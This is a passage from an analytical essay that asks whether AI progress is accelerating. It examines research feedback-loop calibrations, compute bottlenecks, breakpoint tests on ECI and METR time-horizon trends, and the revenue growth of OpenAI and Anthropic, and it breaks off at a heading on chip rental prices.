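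An upward bend doesn't show that the gain is above one either. If the gain rose from 0.2 to 0.5 as companies found more uses for AI in research, growth would eventually rise from 1.25 to 2 times the outside rate. Growth would then be 60% faster, but it would stop accelerating once the gain stopped rising.

### How strong is the research loop?

Cunningham and colleagues divide the research loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

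gain = return to research × research effort per ECI point × ECI points per log unit of efficiency

The return to research is *a*/(1 − *p*), the percentage growth in efficiency that goes with 1% growth in research effort over the long run. They put it at 1, because they estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the last link, they regress ECI scores on the logarithm of training compute and use the slope, about 6.5 points for each log unit (a 2.7-fold increase in compute). This assumes that tripling the efficiency of algorithms helps a model as much as tripling its training compute. The gain then reaches 1 if each ECI point adds 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

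The middle link is the hardest to estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly found that AI made engineers faster at all. In a 2026 survey for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold increase is about 9% a point, or 0.087 in logarithms:

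gain = 1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 = 0.56

A gain of 0.56 is below the threshold, but if it stayed at that level, the loop would eventually make growth 2.3 times as fast as outside inputs alone would.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how uncertain the result is:

| Assumption changed | Loop gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Engineers are twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| The fourfold increase applies to only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
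| The whole increase came with the last 8 ECI points | 1.13 |
| The return to research is 1.9 | 1.07 |
| Efficiency improves tenfold a year, with effort still tripling | 1.18 |
| The last link is 5 points per log unit | 0.43 |

The lower estimates are easy to defend. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Human labour is also only one input to research, and they cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which is the basis for the third row. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and they expect each new point to add more to research than the last. The tenfold rate in the table is also a published estimate, which covers all kinds of algorithmic improvement combined.

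So we can't tell from the calculation which side of the threshold AI is on. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The arbitrary scale of the ECI does not affect the gain. Doubling every gap in the index would halve the effort added per point and double the points per log unit, and the two changes cancel. A bigger concern is that the regression behind the 6.5 may attribute some of the effect of better algorithms to compute, which would make both the slope and the gain too high.

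### Evidence on the links

Most published estimates of the return to research are above 1, the value used in the calibration. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects several estimates from Epoch AI's research. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

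These figures matter most after full automation. If AI does all the research and no other input is scarce, a 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to research effort, and the loop gain equals the return to research. Chan and colleagues calculate that at the estimated values, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about 18 months. At that pace, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

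However, the estimates compare the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. As with Johansen's trending series, the ratio of the two measures the return to research only if the research produced the gains. If some of the gains came from more computing power for experiments, and effort is measured only by the number of people, the estimated return is too high. Eth and Davidson's figure for image recognition measures effort by the number of researchers publishing in the field.

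Evidence on the link from AI ability to research is more direct but harder to quantify. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that delegating AI development to AI systems is speeding up its work. METR has also estimated the speed-up at Anthropic.

One experiment suggests that returns to spending on AI agents diminish quickly. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human labour held up much better. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that running more agents currently adds little, though the result comes from a single run on one problem. It also concerns spending more on the same agents, and a more capable agent might get much further with the same money.

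### The loop through revenue and computing power

The second loop in the model runs through the revenue that pays for computing power and data. Its strength adds to that of the research loop, so two loops that are each too weak can cross the threshold together. If *r* is the gain of the research loop, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

*r* + *m*(*k* + *d*) + *q* > 1

Here *m* is the proportional increase in a company's budget caused by one more ECI point, and *k* and *d* are the effects of training compute and data on ability, in points per log unit. The last term, *q*, covers spending on experiments and on running AI researchers. The condition assumes that purchases of computing power and data rise in proportion to the budget.

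Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calibration, partly because it is slower, but a rough calculation suggests that it could determine whether growth accelerates. With *r* at 0.56 and *k* at 6.5, and ignoring *d* and *q*, the condition holds if each ECI point raises the budget by about 7%. Between mid-2023 and mid-2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose by about 14% for each ECI point the best model gained. If better models caused just over half of that increase, and budgets rose in step with revenue, the two loops together would meet the condition.

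Neither condition is established. The 14% is a ratio of two growth rates, and some of the revenue came from customers who were slow to adopt models that already existed. The calculation also relies on the 0.56, so the doubts about that figure apply here too.

The assumption about budgets is also doubtful because AI companies fund most of their spending with investors' money. Cunningham and colleagues note that those investors respond largely to what they expect companies to earn later. If half of a company's budget came from customers and half from investors whose contribution didn't depend on revenue, a 10% rise in revenue would raise the budget by only 5%. That would double the revenue growth needed per ECI point. Revenue and computing power could even rise together for years while companies spent hardly any of the revenue on chips.

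Investors can also strengthen the loop. If an impressive model persuades them to invest more right away, ability affects computing power sooner than it could through revenue. But the same companies would lose funding if investors became pessimistic while the models were still improving. Measuring this part of the loop would require data on how the cost and amount of funding respond to new models, which Cunningham and colleagues list as missing evidence.

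*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole economy. In its model, research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years.

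An earlier essay from Forethought, a research organisation, estimates the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI has automated the research at about 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs, and 80% for making more chips. Historical returns to research support the high figure for chip designs. Eth and Davidson report that each doubling of cumulative research spending on computing hardware has coincided with five to seven halvings in the cost of computing power, although they think this may overstate the effect. The hardware loops are slower because factories take years to build.

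Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the Davidson model, notes that if the loops are only just strong enough, the effects may take many decades to appear. A loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce rapid progress if it starts fast. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which AI researchers' first doubling of efficiency takes a month and their return to research is 0.7. Progress slows from the beginning, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first year.

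### Would a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

Even if AI did all the thinking, testing ideas would still require chips. How much this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more thinking can make up for less computing power. Suppose both inputs matter equally at first, the number of chips is fixed, and the amount of thinking grows a hundredfold. Research effort then grows about 30-fold if *σ* is 2, but slightly less than doubles if *σ* is 0.5. In the second case, no amount of additional thinking could raise research effort beyond double its starting level.

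Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to estimate *σ* from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards computing power between 2014 and 2024, as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Their first model gives a *σ* of 2.58, which implies that thinking could largely replace computing power. Their second model, which assumes that useful experiments must get bigger as the best AI models do, gives −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a *σ* of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

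The two results imply different conditions for the software loop to accelerate. If *σ* is above one, the loop accelerates when *p* + *a* is above one, as in the simple equation. If *σ* is below one, acceleration requires *p* alone to be above one. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They use 27 yearly observations, and the main variables in the first model have strong trends, so some of the apparent relation may be spurious. The second has an R² of 0.98, but Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. They also used training compute as an explanatory variable, which puts the same data on both sides of the equation. They warn that this estimate in particular could be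 badly wrong.

Better data is lacking, so the disagreement is mostly about whether small experiments are informative. Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this doesn't help because the same algorithms also increase the effective size of the best models, and the experiments have to grow with them. Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales.

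Past algorithms may also be a poor guide to what researchers could find with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies may have developed methods suited to large training runs because their training runs were growing. If companies could no longer expand their runs, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size.

Tasks that only humans can do would cause a different bottleneck. If such tasks took 20% of the time in a research project and AI did everything else instantly, the project could go only five times as fast, however many AI systems worked on it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology separately. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that need a human. If doubling the level of technology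 cut that share from 20% to 14%, the maximum speedup would rise from five times to about seven. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

Time can be a bottleneck too. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time needed to complete each loop shrinks towards zero. In the earlier example with an exponent of 1.2, the first doubling takes almost eight months and each one after that takes 13% less time than the one before. If every doubling required a new three-month training run, growth would stop accelerating after seven doublings and stay at 16-fold a year.

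In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a million AI researchers help only if they can divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results. If methods for coordinating them improve too slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

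A loop's gain can be above one for a while and then fall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5, because the first process still uses 50.

The second process's share of the cost falls from a half to one-eleventh after the first improvement, and the loop weakens in the same proportion, so a gain of 1.2 would drop to about 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and they think spurts are likely because AI will be better at some parts of AI development than others. Improvements that a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster, are likely to come first. Some of these also have a low ceiling. A program that already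 uses half of a chip's potential can at most double its speed.

We can't tell from an indicator's slope whether growth is in a spurt or at the start of a lasting acceleration. It would help to know which parts of the research AI is speeding up and how much more those parts can improve.

Acceleration could also last but be limited to some kinds of work. The research loop needs AI systems that are good at improving AI, and in the model of Cunningham and colleagues, their ability at other work doesn't affect the condition for that loop. AI could therefore get better at finding efficient algorithms, writing software and proving theorems at an accelerating rate while its progress in work that is harder to check stayed steady. Discoveries from the research loop might later speed up progress in that other work, for instance if AI found a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples. Until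 then, the acceleration would be clearest in measures that rely heavily on coding and mathematics, such as the ECI and METR's time horizon.

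## Have capability measures sped up?

Both the ECI and METR's time horizon have risen faster since sometime in 2024. If a feedback loop were driving AI takeoff, progress should keep accelerating, so it matters whether the rate of progress rose once or is still rising.

### The April 2024 breakpoint

Epoch AI put a date on the change using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had set a new record on the ECI and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, the date at which the slope changes:

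ECI = *a* + *bt* + *c* · max(0, *t* − *τ*)

Here *τ* is the breakpoint, *b* is the slope before it and *b* + *c* is the slope after it. Of the 5,000 dates tested as breakpoints, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it. A similar analysis of METR's data showed a 40% speed-up in time-horizon growth in October 2024.

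The margins of error are wide. The 90% interval for the later slope runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Progress also slowed before the break, which accounts for part of the speed-up. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, reached only 126.6 almost a year later.

Oddly, the whole interval for the date falls before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. This may be because the method fits two lines that have to meet, which can't represent a sudden jump. Epoch AI's newer analysis fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Those lines are 4.7 points apart on the day the first reasoning models came out, and they cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards. Forcing the lines to meet therefore tends to put the bend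 several months before the jump.

One data point probably makes this worse. The breakpoint analysis dates Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 132.3 to May 2024, but in the newer data, the May version scores 127.2 and the September version scores 132.7.

### Searching for a break date

Choosing the break date from the data makes a bend look more significant than it is. Even a straight trend with random noise will seem to bend somewhere, and a search finds the place where the noise bends it most. Ten independent tests at the 5% level on data with no bend would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The 5,000 dates are far from independent, since there are only 17 models, but searching them still raises the chance of a false positive.

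Epoch AI allowed for some of this by using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra fitted quantity. The two-line model fits two more quantities than a single line, the change in slope and its date, yet its AIC was still 5.2 lower. That amounts to odds of about 13.5 to 1 in favour of the bend. But with only 17 readings, the usual small-sample correction to the AIC cuts those odds to about 4 to 1.

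The published AIC values also allow a rough significance test. If Epoch AI had named 8 April 2024 in advance, a bend this clear would appear in data with a straight-line trend about 0.7% of the time. Counting the date as an additional fitted quantity raises that to about 3%. The 3% figure is still only a guide, because without a bend the date has no true value, so the standard theory behind the test does not apply.

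Epoch AI also resampled its 17 records 2,000 times, and the two-line model had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples. But those samples came from data that already appeared to bend. Measuring how often the search finds a bend in a straight trend would require simulating many straight trends with realistic noise and running the whole search on each.

Ho and colleagues did the opposite check, using synthetic data to test whether their benchmark framework could detect an acceleration built into the data. Passing this test would show that the framework can detect a real acceleration, but it might still report one when the trend is steady.

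### Eight curves and four measures

A better safeguard is to test each curve on models it hasn't seen. In April 2026 Epoch AI did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. It compared eight curves:

| Curve | Formula | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | constant within each group |
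| Piecewise line | at most one bend, if the data justify it | changes once at most |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)ᵖ, with *p* above 1 | keeps rising |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*eᶜᵗ | rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | becomes infinite at date *t*₀ |

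Epoch AI tested the curves using an expanding window. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict later scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, continuing to the end of the record. It judged the curves mainly by the average size of their errors over the following six months, a period it chose beforehand. Its broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, including one that used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

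Three of the four measures sped up, and fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted them best overall. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On the WeirdML index, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a speedup.

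The expanding window doesn't remove hindsight completely. Epoch AI drew up its list of curves in 2026, when it was already well known that reasoning models had changed the trend. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to include a reasoning split. Still, the evidence for a speed-up in coding and mathematics is much stronger than the 17-model breakpoint alone provides.

### A new method or a feedback loop?

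The pattern looks more like the arrival of a new method than the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. In Epoch AI's newer data, the first reasoning models start 4.7 points above the trend line for non-reasoning models, about nine months of progress at the old rate. A self-sustaining acceleration should steepen the trend gradually. If AI had been speeding up all AI research, non-reasoning models should also have improved faster, but their scores follow a straight line of 6 points a year up to the last one in the data, GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

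That comparison is not quite fair. Companies had good reason to move their best people and most of their spare computing power to reasoning models, so non-reasoning models may have improved slowly because companies neglected them. "Reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Epoch AI notes that companies were using more reinforcement learning, letting models use more computing power on each answer, and having them write out their reasoning.

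Some of the faster growth could come from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that can't last. In its notes on training compute, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 took about 10% as much computing power as its pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. A slide from xAI's launch of Grok 4 implied that the two were about equal for that model. While reinforcement learning is a small part of the total, a company can expand it tenfold without expanding the whole training run much. Once it is half the total, it can't grow much faster than the total does. However, there was no sign of a slowdown by June 2026, when the best ECI score was slightly above the trend.

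A constant rise of 14 points a year doesn't rule out a feedback loop either, since a loop with a gain below one also produces a straight line. But there is no clear evidence in the data that the rate kept rising after the jump.

### Why very different futures fit the same data

Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the reasoning split, so it could not identify a precise growth path. Over a short period, a gently accelerating curve dips only slightly below a straight line in the middle, and the scatter of individual models can hide that dip.

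The 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's newer data show how little the past restricts the future. Fitting three of the eight curves to them gives these results, with the average miss calculated as a root mean square:

| Curve | Average miss, in points | End of 2026 | June 2027 | June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.06 | 170 | 176 | 190 |
| Quadratic | 1.01 | 172 | 180 | 200 |
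| Hyperbola that becomes infinite in September 2029 | 1.10 | 178 | 195 | 275 |

The hyperbola's end date is an arbitrary choice for illustration, so the 275 is not a forecast. The hyperbola fits the past almost exactly as well as the straight line, but by June 2028 the two are 85 points apart. The table shows that a good fit to 21 months of data is no reason to prefer either steady progress or a singularity over the other.

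The quadratic fitted to all 13 models estimates that the yearly gain increases by 2.6 points each year, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +8, so there is no clear acceleration. Leaving out the first model, o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, raises the estimate to 8.2 and the interval to roughly 2 to 15, which makes the acceleration statistically significant.

The choice of dates has a similar effect. The best score rose at 9.5 points a year between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, then at 18 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Splitting the period at GPT-5 Pro exaggerates this apparent second speed-up, because that model is further below the trend line than any of the other 12.

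### Acceleration depends on the scale

Whether an index accelerates depends partly on its scale. If ability on the ECI rises linearly, as *C* = *a* + *bt*, then exp(*C*) grows exponentially at the constant rate *b*. A chart of exp(*C*) would show larger gains each year, even though the models and their ranking are the same.

For any other scale *y* = *f*(*C*), the bend in the new series is its second derivative:

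*y*″ = *f*″(*C*) · (*C*′)² + *f*′(*C*) · *C*″

The last term carries over any bend already in *C*, and the first term comes from the change of scale. If *C* is a straight line, *C*″ is zero, so a scale that curves upward creates an acceleration and one that curves downward creates a slowdown. Only a change of the form *f*(*C*) = *pC* + *q*, which stretches or shifts the whole scale evenly, preserves the shape of *C*.

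Rescaling can also remove a bend. In the breakpoint analysis, counting each point below the April 2024 level as 1.85 points would give both lines a slope of 15.5 a year, eliminating the speed-up. We can't tell from release dates which scale is right, and the ECI's own scale depends on the choice of a logistic curve.

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, human working time, but this doesn't solve the problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, which was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier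 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The best models crossed that range between 2023 and late 2024, just when the trend seems to bend. Even so, the flat stretch is unlikely to have caused the speed-up in METR's published time horizons, because METR calculates them as if the stretch didn't exist. Nguyen and Fithian found that, after an even rescaling, the published estimates almost coincide with their own direct measure of AI ability. But horizons calculated with their more accurate curve would jump as models crossed the flat stretch, even if ability were improving steadily, because a small gain in ability there would produce a large gain in horizon.

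Some comparisons avoid the problem of scale, because the time it takes to get from one score to another is the same on any scale that keeps models in the same order. If two groups of models cover the same range of scores, we can compare their speeds directly. But the record-setting reasoning models start at 136.6 and the non-reasoning ones end at 137.6, so their rates of 14 and 6 points a year come from almost entirely different parts of the scale.

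Rescaling ability also leaves the delays between models unchanged. The first non-reasoning model to match o1-mini was GPT-4.5, which arrived five and a half months later. That delay supports the jump in September 2024 but not the faster rate afterwards. Rescaling doesn't change the computing power needed to reach a fixed score either, so if its yearly rate of decline increased, rescaling couldn't explain the increase.

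### Models that outgrow the tests

The newest ECI trend that Epoch AI has published with full data uses scores from 1 September 2026 and is still a straight line, rising 14 points a year. No model released between 9 June and mid-August beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, though Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came within 1.5 points. By mid-August the trend had reached 164.5, and the 90% range for the next record was 161 to 170, so the pause was well within normal variation.

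Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of the 164 to 174 range projected for November from the September trend, but the index's change of method makes the comparison doubtful. The range is also too wide for one new model to show much about whether progress has sped up. If the rate had doubled to 28 points a year in June 2026, a typical record would have taken about five months to rise above the range. With a 20% increase, records could stay within the range for years, although a new line fitted to several later models would show the change sooner.

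Time horizons had become hard to measure by early 2026. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. In January, METR had introduced a larger task suite and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The new estimates generally fell within the earlier margins of error, but the best models soon succeeded at most of the longer tasks too.

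When a model passes most of the longest tasks, its 50% time horizon is longer than any task researchers have tested, so they have to extrapolate. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours and the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. A model that succeeds at 75% of the 16-hour tasks then has a horizon of 57 hours. At 80% the horizon is 79 hours, and at 85% it is 119 hours. With 20 tasks of that length, passing 17 instead of 15 would roughly double the estimate.

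The estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 show how uncertain short-term trends can be. In January 2026, when Opus 4.5's time horizon was estimated at about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was estimated at about 12 hours, and Cotra decided that the forecast had been much too conservative. At face value, the horizon had more than doubled in under three months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true change could have been anything from almost no gain to a thirteenfold one.

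The long-run growth rate of time horizons is easier to measure than any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including human attempts that failed. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying every horizon by the same number does not change the slope of the trend on a logarithmic chart. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for example if METR had recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

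METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds much harder tests. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the new tasks include some that take humans far longer than the original ones and some that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, which is fast progress but not a further acceleration, because the doubling time stays the same.

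The best models would fail some longer tasks again, but using those tasks brings back the problem of scale. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relation between human time and AI difficulty may not hold beyond the current range. If the relation has another flat stretch at, say, 50 to 200 hours, the time horizon could rise quickly through it without an unusual gain in ability. If the relation gets steeper there, the time horizon could grow more slowly while ability kept rising at the same rate.

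The open-ended tasks test whether the gains extend to work that computers can't easily check. In one, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the weak results. These results come from a single round, so nobody can tell yet whether models' judgement is improving slowly from a low level or has sped up along with coding and mathematics. METR would need to repeat the tests on several generations of models to find out.

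## Do revenue, usage, computing costs and economic output show acceleration?

Revenue avoids the problem of scale that makes benchmark trends hard to interpret, because a doubling in dollars is a doubling on any chart. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, favours it as a benchmark because it is the hardest to game. In spring 2026, Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, looked fairly straight on a logarithmic chart, but that it grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annualised 8× in early 2026.

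### A total can accelerate when its parts do not

Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing at 3–4× a year and Anthropic at 10×. Simply adding two such companies together produces acceleration. Suppose firm A starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5× every year, while firm B starts at 1 and grows 10× every year:

| | Firm A | Firm B | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
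| Year 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1× |
| Year 2 | 122.5 | 100 | 222.5 | 4.9× |
| Year 3 | 428.8 | 1,000 | 1,428.8 | 6.4× |

Neither firm's growth rate changes. The total speeds up because its growth is an average of the two rates, weighted by each firm's share of revenue at the start of the year:

growth of total = *s* × 10 + (1 − *s*) × 3.5

Firm B's share, *s*, rises from 9% to 22% to 45%. The total's growth rate rises towards 10× a year and then levels off. Until then, the total curves upwards on a logarithmic chart, and a test for explosive growth could detect this curve.

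A rough check with the real figures suggests that the changing mix of the two companies explains some of the 2026 speed-up from 4.7× a year, but not all of it. At the end of 2025 their combined run rate was $30 billion, of which Anthropic had about $9 billion. If Anthropic had then grown at 10× a year and OpenAI at 3.5×, the total would have reached about $104 billion by the end of September 2026, a pace of 5.3× a year. It actually reached about $121 billion, a pace of 6.4×. Anthropic reached about $71 billion instead of the expected $51 billion, which more than made up for a small shortfall at OpenAI.

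### Is the faster company the real signal?

Even if this arithmetic is right, averaging the companies may hide the important part. If AI is becoming valuable in a new way, the first sign might well be one company's success with one kind of product. Fortune (2026) links Anthropic's growth to a surge in professionals using its software for tasks such as coding, the ability most relevant to speeding up AI research.

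Customers switching from OpenAI can't explain much of Anthropic's growth. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue run rate at $65 billion at the end of July, a gain of $56 billion in seven months. OpenAI's run rate was $40 billion by mid-August, about $5 billion less than it would have been if it had grown 3.5× a year. Most of Anthropic's gain was therefore either new spending or money that would have gone somewhere other than OpenAI.

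Anthropic's growth counts as acceleration only if it exceeds the company's own earlier rate, as it did in the first three months of 2026, when revenue roughly tripled. Todd calculated that revenue would grow 81-fold in a year at that pace, but doubted that the pace could last because there wasn't enough computing power to serve so much demand.

Todd's test was whether Anthropic, once it had most of the revenue, would slow to OpenAI's growth rate or stay near 10×, which would be an acceleration for the industry. The third-quarter results are initial evidence. The figures are in billions of dollars, and the last column annualizes the latest quarter's growth.

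| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Growth over the year | Latest quarter, annualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.4 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 12× | 4.6× |
| OpenAI | about 3.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 2.6× | 5.0× |
| Both | 5.2 | 18.3 | 27.0 | 5.2× | 4.8× |

The Anthropic figures come from the company's stock-market filing, as summarised in Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). The OpenAI figures come from press reports, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies' combined growth rate was close to 5× a year, almost the same as Todd's figure for 2025.

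The comparison is imperfect because the companies count sales differently. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of the revenue from some of its cloud partnerships. This inflates Anthropic's weight in the total but shouldn't affect either company's growth rate much unless the proportion of sales through partners changes.

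Quarterly revenue is also slow to show changes in growth, since each figure is an average over three months. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, a pace of only 2.4× a year. The pace was about 1.7× a year in August and September, then 4.9× in October. Ehsan explains that Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month can change the figure a lot. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Anthropic warns investors that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

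Revenue growth can slow even when growth in demand does not. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to buy a lot of computing power at short notice and at high prices. Lower prices for new models and contract discounts also took about $600 million, or about 5% of second-quarter revenue, off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Without these price cuts and discounts, growth would have been roughly 52% instead of 47%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%.

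### Users, spending per user and tokens

Revenue can be split into three parts:

revenue = users × use per user × price per unit of use

The number of users is growing much more slowly than revenue. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. That share grew 1.3× in a year when the leading companies' revenue grew 4.7×. Spending per user would have risen about 3.6× if American workers were typical of all customers. The companies also sell to consumers and to other countries, so American workers aren't typical, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

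The share of workers who use AI can't accelerate for long, because it can only rise another 2.4-fold before it reaches 100%. It also may not rise smoothly. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that some recent surveys found workplace use falling.

Business spending has grown fastest. Over the year to September 2026, the number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900, or 12.5×, nearly the same as the growth in its revenue. That count includes existing customers that raised their spending, for example from $50,000 to $150,000, as well as new ones, so the similar growth rates don't show that Anthropic grew by finding new customers rather than by selling more to each one.

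凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter and now make up about half of its revenue. That implies business revenue rose from roughly $2.5 billion to $5 billion while consumer revenue rose from $4.2 billion to $5 billion. These are annual growth rates of 16× for business and 2× for consumers. The two-firm example therefore applies inside OpenAI too. If both rates continued, the company's total growth would speed up every quarter as business sales became a larger share of revenue, even though neither rate had increased.

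Counting tokens of text seems to measure use more directly, but the count could rise steeply from lower prices and longer answers alone. AI companies bill customers by the token, and Rosalsky (2026), in *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age*, describes how economists now use tokens to track AI's spread through the economy. The comparison with electricity is a little misleading, because a kilowatt-hour is always the same amount of energy, while the number of tokens needed to answer a question changes. Models' answers to benchmark questions get about 2.2 times longer each year, so the same question uses more tokens. Korinek and McKelvey also find that the price of a token from a model of fixed ability falls by about 97% a year, so a customer with an unchanged budget could buy about 35 times as many tokens after a year.

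### The rental price of AI chips

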